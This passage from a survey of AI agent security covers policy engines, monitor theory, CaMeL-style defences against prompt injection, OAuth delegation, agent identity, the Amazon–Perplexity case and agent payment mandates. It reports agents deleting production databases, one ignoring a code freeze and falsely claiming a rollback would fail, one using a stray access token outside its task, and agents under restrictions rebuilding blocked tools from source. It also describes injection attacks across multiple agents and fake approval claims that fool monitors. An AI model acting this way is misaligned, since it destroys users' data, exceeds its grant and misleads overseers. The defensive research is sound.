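The engine receives a tool call as structured data, including the tool's name, the arguments and the identity of the user. It applies the matching rule with the highest priority. In AARM, Errico's specification, the engine can allow the call, deny it, change its arguments, send it to a person for approval, or hold it until more information arrives.

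Brooker (2026), of Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives an example rule in Cedar, the policy language that OpenShell is also adopting. The rule permits use of a refund tool only if the logged-in user is `refund-agent` and the amount is under $500. AWS applies such rules in a gateway that refuses every tool call unless a rule permits it, so forgetting to write a rule blocks legitimate calls rather than letting unauthorized ones through.

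Cedar evaluates each request separately, which makes its rules easier to audit (InfoQ, 2026). But an agent could issue a hundred refunds of $499 without breaking Brooker's rule. Enforcing a daily spending limit, or a ban on outside emails after the agent reads customer records, requires knowing what the agent did earlier. AARM therefore requires the engine to keep a record of the session, including earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.

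AARM also describes a way to measure how far an agent has drifted from the user's request, by comparing the meanings of the request and the latest action. This measure is an estimate, so a rule that relies on it is a probabilistic control even though code enforces it.

### Where to intercept a call

Errico compares four places to put the check.

| Place | What the engine can check | What it misses |
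|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Calls to the tool servers behind it, with their arguments | Shell commands, local files, direct web requests, and usually the user's original request |
| Software library in the agent | Calls that pass through its hooks, along with the conversation and the agent's memory | Tools without a hook, and hostile code that calls a tool directly |
| Operating system | File access, network connections and new processes | The purpose of an operation and the contents of encrypted traffic |
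| Hook in a vendor's hosted agent | Whatever the vendor passes on | Anything the vendor runs without calling the hook |

Checks in a library inside the agent have the most context but are fairly easy to bypass. Checks in the operating system are the hardest to bypass, but a connection to a mail server looks the same there whether the email contains a meeting time or a customer list. Errico therefore doesn't accept operating-system checks alone as meeting the specification, and recommends them as a backstop for one of the other three. The specification also forbids letting calls through unchecked when the policy engine fails.

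### Strands Box

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier tool calls and their results. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes the open-source sandbox that AWS later built around Dogwood. Strands Box confines the agent with Seatbelt and sends its actions through separate checkpoints for shell commands, Python code, MCP servers and network traffic. All the checkpoints use the same policy engine and write to the same history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read a customer's file, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it.

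Another rule could allow `git push` only after the tests pass. In an AWS demonstration, a rule limits an agent to three Slack posts in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell it needs to wait.

Users could easily overlook a gap in Strands Box's policy enforcement. If they give the agent direct access to a folder in the settings, the operating system enforces that access and the policy engine doesn't check or record reads from the folder, so reading a secret stored there wouldn't trigger a rule about secrets. Brooker also concedes that the design depends on more code than a plain sandbox does, including complex interpreters, and that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS offers Strands Box as a developer preview, so far only for Macs with Apple chips.

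### One rule as a state machine

A rule might forbid an agent from sending anything outside the company after it reads a secret. This rule has two states, because the engine needs to remember only whether the agent has read a secret.

| Current state | Read a secret | Read anything else | Send inside the company | Send outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Allow, change to "secret read" | Allow | Allow | Allow |
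| Secret read | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny |

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test reads the issue thread on a public website and posts a question there. The engine allows both actions, and the state is still "no secret read". The agent then opens `.env`, a file of passwords that the tests need, and the state changes. When the agent posts the test results in the company's chat, the engine allows it because the message stays inside the company.

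Now suppose the agent opens `.env` before it posts the same question. The state is already "secret read" when the agent tries to post, so the engine denies the call.

The rule applies whatever the message contains, so it blocks a harmless question as well as a stolen password. It would also stop the agent from pushing its fix to a public repository. The rule can still miss a real leak. If nobody listed `.env` as a secret, reading it doesn't change the state. If the agent copies a password into its notes, a new session starts in the first state and can send the notes out, unless the engine treats them as secret too.

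### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists were studying monitors of this kind long before language models existed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds on two of their results. In 2000 Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a set of permitted sequences of actions, and it is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has a finite beginning that no continuation can make permissible. The rule about secrets is a safety property because once the agent has sent the outside message, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is not, because a late confirmation could always still arrive.

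In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that edit automata can enforce more rules than monitors that can only halt a program, because they can also suppress actions and insert them later. An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing both.

Ray shows that this doesn't apply to an agent's action gate, which has to decide on each action before it takes effect. If the gate allows a payment, it can't reverse it later, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to send the confirmation.

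Ray calls a gate sound if no series of proposed actions can cause a violation that it fails to stop, and transparent if it never alters the actions of an agent that is following the policy. The first theorem assumes the gate always gets correct answers to factual questions, such as whether a file is secret. Under that assumption, a gate can be both sound and transparent for exactly the safety properties its memory can track. The rule about secrets needs one bit of memory, and a daily cap on payments needs a running total for each recipient. Letting the gate replace actions as well as block them doesn't add any properties for which it can be both sound and transparent.

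The assumption fails for a rule like "never email personal data to strangers", because someone or something has to judge what counts as personal data. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that when a model makes that judgement, each tolerated miss rate comes with a minimum rate of false blocks. Combining models or adding code around them can't lower that minimum unless the combined system has more information. As with repeated attacks, an agent that proposes many violations is likely to get some through even when the miss rate is low.

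Blocking also changes what an agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Records of ungated runs therefore can't show how often a gate will have to block an action.

Developers can still choose a threshold that keeps the expected share of unsafe runs below a target, as long as future violations resemble the examples used to set the threshold. But meeting the target may require blocking everything, as it did for all 23 models at a 5% target when Ray tested them on short instructions from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. An attacker who can add text to the model's input also undermines the guarantee. A short false claim that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven models.

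Ray also ran a small agent through 949 attack scenarios. A gate that used an even smaller model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. These models are far weaker than those in current products, so the results are more useful for illustrating the theory than for predicting how well a good gate would work.

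### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

The rule about secrets blocks harmless messages because the engine tracks what the agent has read, not what goes into each message. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks the data itself. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a meeting time.

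A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes the whole plan as a short program, roughly like this:

```python
messages = read_channel("general")
address = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(to=address, body="Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It reads the channel and labels the messages as untrusted. To run the second line, it gives the messages to another model, which has no tools and can only return an address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable that is also labeled untrusted, and the planning model never receives the address.

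The interpreter applies the rules for sending messages before it runs the third line. Each value has a label that records where the value came from and who may read it, so a rule can block messages to any address that didn't come from a trusted source.

A stranger's instruction in the channel to forward the company's files has no effect, because the program contains no step that forwards files. A stranger could instead post a false address for Bob. The program stays the same, but the second model may extract the false address, and then only the check on the label prevents the message from going to the stranger. The check also refuses Bob's real address if it came from the channel.

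Agents complete fewer tasks under these strict rules. *Ajar*, the study of agents' privileges introduced above, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks. The share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 77.3% to 73.2% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference between the models may be chance. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. CaMeL blocked the correct payment, presumably because the new amount came from the notice.

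CaMeL also uses more computing. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, cite a 2.8-fold token overhead from the original evaluation.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its rules at each tool call, so it may not detect a forbidden plan until most of the work is done. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan's code into a state machine before any tool runs. A program called a model checker then searches every path through the state machine for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT prompts the planning model with a description of that path to get a corrected plan.

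Because CaMeLoT has the complete plan, it can also enforce rules that a gate with only the history cannot. For example, it can reject a plan that opens an incident ticket and never resolves or escalates it. This guarantees that the plan includes one of those steps, but not that the step will succeed.

The researchers wrote seven unsafe versions of a security analyst's plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. The more useful result is that CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo in advance. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

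The two systems agreed on most AgentDojo tasks, but both blocked 17 of the 97 even though the test contained no attacks. In another 22 tasks, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers expect better planning models to reduce these failures.

### When agents instruct other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates this with three agents that each run CaMeL. The user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent fetches the applicant data from a database where an attacker has planted an instruction to email it to an outside address. The coordinator's program inserts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages.

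The third agent treats that request as its user's instructions, so its planning model reads the attacker's text as trusted and adds the email to its plan. Every agent follows CaMeL's rules, but the data loses its label when it passes from one agent to the next.

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool. The other carries data with its labels, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL.

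The 12.9% is an average over five models, and most of it comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can no longer measure how much CaMeL helps a strong model. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attacks that adapt to it.

On another benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance work, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Stronger models may lose less because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output without having read it. *Ajar* found a larger loss for Sonnet 5 than for Haiku 4.5, however, so a stronger model doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

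### How much privilege the defences leave open

An agent can have a low attack success rate even when its defence is weak. If the model ignores a planted instruction, it never makes the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would have blocked it. *Ajar* therefore skips the agent and sends calls directly to the defence. In the rent task, the necessary call changes the rent to the new amount, while the harmful call uses the same tool to redirect a different standing payment to an attacker's account.

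The researchers generated 3,551 distinct calls for AgentDojo's tasks, most of them unnecessary. They weighted each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible payment. The table gives the results with Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the rules.

| Defence | How it decides | Unneeded privilege left open | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
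|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Code checks where each value came from | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes rules for the task and updates them as results arrive | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | A model writes rules once, before the task | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4%, 89.0% |

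The first four are too close to rank by the privilege they leave open, but they differ widely in how much work they let the agent finish. Progent and AC4A leave nearly the same amount open, yet agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent. Updating the rules seems to help. Without updates, Progent's open privilege rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed.

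Auto mode did only a little better than a plain list of permitted tools, which left 35.5% open. This is partly because auto mode is meant to block dangerous actions, while *Ajar* also counts harmless actions that the task didn't need. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of *Ajar*'s labels, and the rest depend on how the researchers constructed the calls.

### What strict limits cost

Ordinary security restrictions also make agents less effective. Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, first with administrator rights and then under restrictions typical of a large company. The strictest policy limited network access to 205 domains, made most of the filesystem read-only and removed administrator rights.

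Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its costs rose by 21%. These figures include seven tasks that the policy made impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up. Most of the additional failures were timeouts, and most of the rest were wrong solutions. The researchers read 200 runs of two tasks under the strictest policy and attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code.

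Nobody had told the agents about the policy, and they encountered each limit as an ordinary error. An error that names the rule, as in Strands Box, might save some of this effort, though the study didn't test that. More than four-fifths of the additional failures were in the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy, so a company can predict where most failures will occur by replaying known solutions under the policy.

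### Who writes the rules, and how often they are wrong

Even simple rules written by people go wrong. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tested a small policy engine on 14 tool calls, and the engine made the intended decision on 13. It should have asked the user before deleting `/tmp/test`, a temporary folder, but it refused the request because a rule against deleting `/`, the entire disk, matched every path that starts with `/`. The engine was too cautious here, but text patterns can also miss a dangerous command, such as one inside a script.

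Brooker says most people don't want to learn Cedar, so AWS lets them describe a rule in ordinary language and translates it. He admits that Dogwood's rules can look hard to read and write, but says leading coding agents already write them well. *Ajar*'s results are less encouraging. The rules Sonnet 5 wrote for Progent refused about 10% of the calls their tasks needed, and those it wrote for AC4A refused about 28%. Although code enforced the rules consistently, the rules themselves varied from run to run. In three runs of AC4A on identical input, the open privilege ranged from 9.6% to 13.6%. Writing a rule once, having someone review it and reusing it would avoid that variation, though this suits standing limits better than rules for a single task.

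CaMeLoT gives the model less freedom in deriving rules from a user's request. The model fills in fixed forms such as "B only after A". Ordinary code then translates them into logic and rejects any that mention an unknown tool. This catches malformed rules but not well-formed ones that misstate what the user wanted.

Software can also detect rules that could never block anything, if the policy language is simple enough. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. A program can do it for a simpler language that still covers spending caps and "send nothing after access is revoked". This is a reason to keep a policy language simple.

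None of these checks can establish whether a rule suits a company's work. Before enforcing a new rule, the company can run it on recorded tool calls and count the legitimate ones it would have blocked. Ray's result implies that those records can't show what the agent would do after a block, so the company also needs a trial with the rule switched on.

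## Identity and delegated authority for agents

A rule that lets only `refund-agent` issue refunds works only if the policy engine can identify who is making the request. Many agents prevent this by working under their owner's login. Suppose the agent fixing the failing test pushes to GitHub with the developer's own access token. GitHub records the push as the developer's, so if something goes wrong, nobody can tell from its log which of the two was responsible. The agent can also do anything else the developer can, such as changing the settings of an unrelated project. To cut the agent off, the developer has to revoke a token that other programs may also depend on.

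Keeping the token in a proxy outside the sandbox prevents theft but doesn't solve this problem, because GitHub still receives the developer's token.

A company could instead give every agent its own account. Each agent would have its own permissions and log entries, but the log would no longer show who had asked for the work. Anthropic suggests that the eventual answer may combine a separate identity with permissions inherited from the user. In Cowork, each session gives the virtual machine a new token that has fewer permissions than the user. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's access.

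### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth lets a person give a program part of their access. When the developer connects the agent to the issue tracker, the harness opens the tracker's login page in the developer's browser. The developer signs in there, so the agent never receives the password. The page lists what the agent wants to do, such as reading issues. If the developer agrees, an authorisation server, the program that manages consent, issues a token. Simplified, its contents might look like this:

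```json
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": {"sub": "bugfix-agent-7"},
  "aud": "https://tracker.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The token names the developer (`sub`), the agent acting for them (`act`), the only service that should accept it (`aud`), what it permits (`scope`) and when it expires (`exp`). The authorisation server signs the token, so the agent can't change these values. The tracker can then record that the agent read issue 412 on the developer's behalf.

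Many real tokens lack the `act` field and identify only the application. If ten agents run in the same product for the same developer, the tracker can't tell them apart.

Revoking an access token may not end access immediately, because a service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires. Access tokens therefore often last an hour or less. For longer jobs, the harness holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token ends the agent's access once the current access token expires.

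Services can offer very broad scopes. GitHub's older `repo` scope, for example, covers every private repository the user can reach, so a developer who wants to share only one repository has to use one of GitHub's newer token types.

### How MCP applies these rules

Under the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2025), the client requests access on the user's behalf and the authorisation server interacts with the user. The protocol's *Security Considerations* require each MCP server to reject any token meant for another service. Otherwise, a malicious server could take the token a client sends it and use it at another service, such as a company's issue tracker.

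A server also must not forward the client's token to other services. If the tracker's MCP server needs data from a separate database, it must get its own token for that database. Forwarding the client's token would let a caller reach the database directly and make the actual caller hard to identify.

A client that connects to many servers may deal with many authorisation servers, and a malicious one could try to trick it into handing over a login code that another had issued. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that clients must now check the issuer's name when an authorisation response includes it, and must not reuse one issuer's credentials with another. The check doesn't protect against responses that omit the name. Tabata stresses that MCP is spelling out established OAuth practices. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes the stricter rules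 to earlier failures in which servers accepted tokens meant for others or misused their authority on behalf of an outsider.

The July 2026 version also changed how an authorisation server identifies the client program requesting access. Clients used to register themselves with each server. The preferred method is now Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes a description of it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This ties the client to a domain, but it doesn't prove that the copy running on a particular laptop is genuine.

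Companies often don't want each employee to decide which servers an agent may use. An enterprise extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets companies decide through their own login systems. According to MCP's *Identity assertion* documentation, the login system signs a short-lived statement that a given user may reach a given server through a given client, and the client exchanges this statement for an access token. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that the extension became stable in June 2026 and that Anthropic's products, VS Code, Atlassian and Figma support it. Employees no longer get a consent screen for each server, which many would have accepted without reading, but an administrator's careless approval now applies to everyone it covers.

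### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the coding agent asks a second agent to publish the fixed package. If the coding agent passes on its own token, the second agent gets all of the coding agent's permissions, and the log wrongly records the coding agent as the publisher.

OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, avoids this. The second agent presents the token to the authorisation server and receives a new one for the package registry. The new token can have a narrower scope, and it names the second agent as the current actor, with the first agent listed behind it. The registry can therefore record the whole chain, but the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor.

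A valid chain of tokens also doesn't show that the user wanted the final action. In the attack on three CaMeL agents described above, planted text in a database became an instruction when one agent passed it to another, and every token in that chain could still have been valid. If each token exchange narrows the scope, the tokens limit what the last agent can do with such an instruction.

### Limiting permissions to the task

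Delegated tokens usually grant the permissions an agent might need across its whole job, which are far more than any single task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a model could choose the permissions for a task from its description before the agent starts.

The experiment, from September 2026, used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Labels showed which of 15 permissions each task needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run on its own machines, on 500 of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 received only instructions and six examples. Both models then chose permissions for the remaining 100 tasks.

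RoBERTa-large withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted at least one unneeded permission in 23%. Haiku withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%. Using Haiku would therefore interrupt less work but allow more unnecessary access. With only 100 tasks, the difference in withheld permissions is uncertain, as the 95% ranges are roughly 14–30% for RoBERTa-large and 6–19% for Haiku.

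Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a model would be fit for real use only if it withheld a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and had a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Using a fixed list of rules for decisions about outside email reduced the share of tasks in which RoBERTa-large withheld a needed permission from 21% to 18%.

Noyan also reports that the classifier and fixed department limits together removed 84.4% of the available privilege, weighted by risk, while the department limits alone removed 27.9%. The 84.4% figure overstates the system's benefit because the baseline gives every agent all 15 permissions and the total includes needed permissions that the system wrongly removed. The department limits are a more realistic baseline, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the privilege that remained under them.

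The classifier also relies on the task description, so if an attacker has influenced the description, the classifier will grant whatever privileges the task then seems to need. Noyan tested three fixed rules as a backup, such as one against combining database access with web requests. They added nothing when the trained classifier was working. Without the classifier, they reduced the privilege of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

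An agent that lacks a permission can request it partway through a task. MCP supports this, and Tabata notes that clients should keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for new ones. This prevents the agent from losing access it still needs, but it also tends to expand the agent's access during a long task. For a coding agent with a developer nearby, a narrow initial grant with occasional requests for more seems better. The choice is harder for an overnight job, because a missing permission may stop it until morning.

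### How a website can recognise an agent

OAuth works only if the service supports it, and most websites have no OAuth interface for agents. An agent that visits a site through a browser can identify itself in the User-Agent header, but any program can put any name there.

Web Bot Auth lets an operator sign its agent's web requests. The operator creates a key pair, keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a standard address on its domain. The agent sends each request with headers that contain the operator's address, an expiry time and a signature made with the private key. The website fetches the public key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing requests in 2025, and the network company Cloudflare checks these signatures for the sites it protects.

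A valid signature proves that somebody with the operator's private key signed the parts of the request it covers. It doesn't identify the user, or show that the user approved the visit or that the agent is behaving well. An agent compromised by a prompt injection still signs its requests as usual. The signature may cover little more than the site's name, so anyone who copies it could attach it to another request to the same site until it expires, unless the site rejects reused signatures. An unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent whose operator doesn't want it recognised.

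Signing requests is harder for an agent that runs in the user's own browser. If the operator shipped the same private key with every copy of the browser, somebody would extract it. The operator could instead sign each request on its servers, but it would then learn more about which sites its users visit.

An operator also has little reason to sign if the site will respond by blocking its agent.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

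Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the assistant as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

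Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. It reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit appeals court soon paused the order. The Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August.

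The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court described the assistant as taking screenshots on the user's computer and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

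The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company whose own servers contact the website. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting to websites from their own servers. This conflicts with the security advice to run browser agents in a remote browser, which keeps the agent away from the user's logins but runs on the provider's servers.

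The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what that means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon could in theory pursue instead. He sees a case for enforcing a site owner's clearly stated wishes, but also a risk that people will break rules they never thought to look up.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The ruling depended on how the assistant communicates with Amazon, so new facts on that point could revive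 the hacking claim.

Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without having access to them. Meta had also declined to remove Amazon from Muse, which is probably more central to the dispute. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to leave when a site doesn't want them. A signature would make the demand to leave easier to enforce.

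### One purchase under Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A shop that accepts an agent still has to know whether the customer authorised the purchase. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of that authorisation. It uses mandates, which are signed statements that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find running shoes for under $120. The agent chooses a pair for $110, and the shop signs a cart that lists the shoes, the price and the delivery terms. The user's phone displays the cart and, if the user approves, signs it with a key stored in the phone's hardware. This creates a cart mandate. The shop checks that the signature matches the cart it offered, and the user's wallet provider then releases a payment token. The card network and the user's bank also receive a separate payment mandate showing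 that an agent took part, which the bank can consider when deciding whether to approve the payment.

If the shoes are out of stock, the user can sign an intent mandate in advance that states what the agent may buy, the maximum price and when the permission expires. The agent can then buy them while the user is asleep, and the shop can ask the user to confirm if it isn't sure the shoes match the description.

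The mandates help settle who made a mistake. If the shop sends the wrong shoes, the signed cart proves the shop's mistake. If the agent pays $150 under an intent mandate with a limit of $120, the mismatch shows the agent exceeded its authority and somebody failed to check. But if the agent buys a poor pair for $119 because of a planted review, every signature is still valid. A user may also approve a cart without reading it.

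AP2 supplies evidence, but the law and the card networks' rules determine who bears the loss. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but this limit doesn't cover purchases by someone the holder had authorised. It is unclear how courts will treat an agent that had permission to shop but misunderstood what to buy, so users may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

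The card networks' own schemes focus more on recognising approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and replaces the card number with a token tied to one agent and to limits the user has set. Visa also issues tokens for agents, and its Trusted Agent Protocol adds signed web requests, much like Web Bot Auth, so a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot before checkout. AP2 works with several payment methods and doesn't depend on one network's register. The card networks have the advantage of existing dispute rules, and they can exclude an agent that causes too many disputes.

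### Official standards and the privacy objection

Official work on agent identity mostly adapts existing standards. In February 2026 a NIST centre proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify and authorise software and AI agents. It invited comments until April. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. The signed statement in MCP's enterprise extension also comes from a draft submitted to the task force.

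None of this requires an agent to identify itself, and there are good reasons not to require it everywhere. People can read most websites without giving a name. A signature from a large provider reveals only which company's agent is visiting, but the signature of an agent that someone runs themselves could identify that person on every site. Sites could also accept only agents from a few large companies, which would shut out small developers and people who use open-source software.

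In the Amazon case, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined, supported Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

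Anonymous credentials could address part of the privacy objection. An issuer checks an agent or its user once and provides tokens that websites can verify but can't link to the person or to one another. A site could then limit each visitor to, say, 100 requests an hour without knowing who they are. This suits public pages, where a site mainly needs protection from overload, but not bank transfers or pushes to a company's repository, where someone may later need to find out which agent acted and who sent it.

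## Undoing mistakes and surviving crashes

Identifying the agent that deleted a database doesn't restore the data. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service that builds apps from plain-language instructions, deleted the live database of an app it was building for SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

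The agent could do this because the app used the same database for testing and live use. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period without changes, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt. After some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

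Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its restore function and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and normally reads from a copy. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, and publishing the app applies those changes to the live one. Replit flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a converted copy, and waits for approval.

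### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent, Claude running in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the system. When a credential didn't match, the agent searched for a fix and found an access token in an unrelated file.

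The token gave access to everything in the customer's account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. The backups also disappeared from view. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed these systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

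OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, says the company later recovered all the data. PocketOS couldn't have counted on that, because when another customer lost data through the same interface on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

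Claude Code also deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, and Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the owner then added more backups, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent.

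### Why long runs need recovery

Most faults are less dramatic, but small error rates compound over a long task, as they do for browser agents. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a 200-step run finishes without a fault about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, that rises to 82%.

Recovery helps even if the steps don't become more reliable. An agent that restarts from the beginning after every fault needs about 646 steps on average to finish the task, compared with about 202 if it can resume at the failed step. This applies to faults that the runtime can detect, such as a crash or a lost connection. If the agent misreads a file and carries on, nothing triggers a retry.

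Durable execution lets a program resume after a crash. The runtime records the result of each completed step in a log that survives the crash. It then runs the program again from the top, using the saved results instead of repeating those steps. In an example from AI Engineer, a program charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. On the second run, it reads the saved result of the charge and retries only the receipt.

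Ordinary durable programs have to make the same decisions each time they run, but a model might make different ones. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent's task samples a different output, so it proposes logging every model output and tool response. Anthropic's hosted agents keep such a log outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that everything used to be in one container, so the run ended if the container failed.

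### Repeated payments and emails

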